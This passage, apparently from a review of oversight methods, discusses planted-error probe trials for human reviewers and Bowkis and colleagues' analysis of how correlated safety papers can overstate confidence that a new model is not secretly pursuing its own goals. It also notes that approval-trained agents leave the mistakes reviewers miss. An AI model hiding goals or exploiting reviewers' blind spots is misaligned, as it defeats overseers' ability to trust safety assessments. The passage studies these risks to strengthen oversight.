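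The most promising remedy is to plant known errors. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to find a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the 250 real trials contained a T. Adding 50 trials with a known T, followed by feedback, helped the students find more of the real ones, with hardly any extra false alarms. Other remedies, such as making people wait before answering or showing them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at, had mostly failed in earlier studies.

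Planted errors are much less help in catching errors of a different kind from those planted. When the students searched for both T and O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the planted trials. Planted errors also aren't always better than a second reader, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image.

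Planted errors also let an overseer measure how often reviewers carry out a check properly, a number that the guarantees for human verifiers require. Airports in some countries already do this by projecting fictitious weapons into images of real bags. In the United States, screeners who miss too many in a month need extra training.

### Research with shared errors

Planting errors is hardest where nobody knows what the important errors look like. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this is true of AI safety research. They consider a plan in which AI agents study whether the next, more capable model is safe, and people or agents combine the findings into an overall safety assessment. That assessment estimates the probability that the new model isn't secretly pursuing its own goals.

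Researchers can't test whether a system can be trusted by giving a dangerous model the chance to do serious harm. They have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal about the new model. Experts may disagree about these judgements, and may all be wrong. Training agents on human approval can make the problem worse, because the mistakes that survive are those reviewers tend to miss.

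Even correct papers can mislead when combined. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next model is safe, but all depend on the same theory of how models behave. Suppose each paper's result is three times as likely if the model is safe as if it isn't. Multiplying these ratios requires the papers to be independent, unlike adding up risks with the union bound. If they are independent, together they multiply the odds of safety by 3^10, or about 59,000. But if there is a 5% chance that the shared theory is false, and all ten papers would then find the same results even for a dangerous model, together they multiply the odds by only about 20.

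Debate doesn't yet solve this problem. Most debate protocols combine the answers to subclaims by a simple rule, but a safety assessment has to combine uncertain findings that depend on one another in ways that aren't fully known. An agent could make this easier by selecting a few key papers, but the overseer would then have to trust its selection. Bowkis and colleagues suggest asking an agent to produce a few new pieces of research that capture what a large body of work has found. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from these alone, and the first agent would be scored on how well the second did.

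In most sciences, later work corrects such mistakes. A safety assessment may not allow time for that, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. This is also a problem for the debate safety case, which treats AI research in a sealed datacentre as work that can tolerate some errors. A false research paper does no harm if the company withdraws it before acting on it, but once the company has relied on it to release a model, withdrawing it may no longer help.
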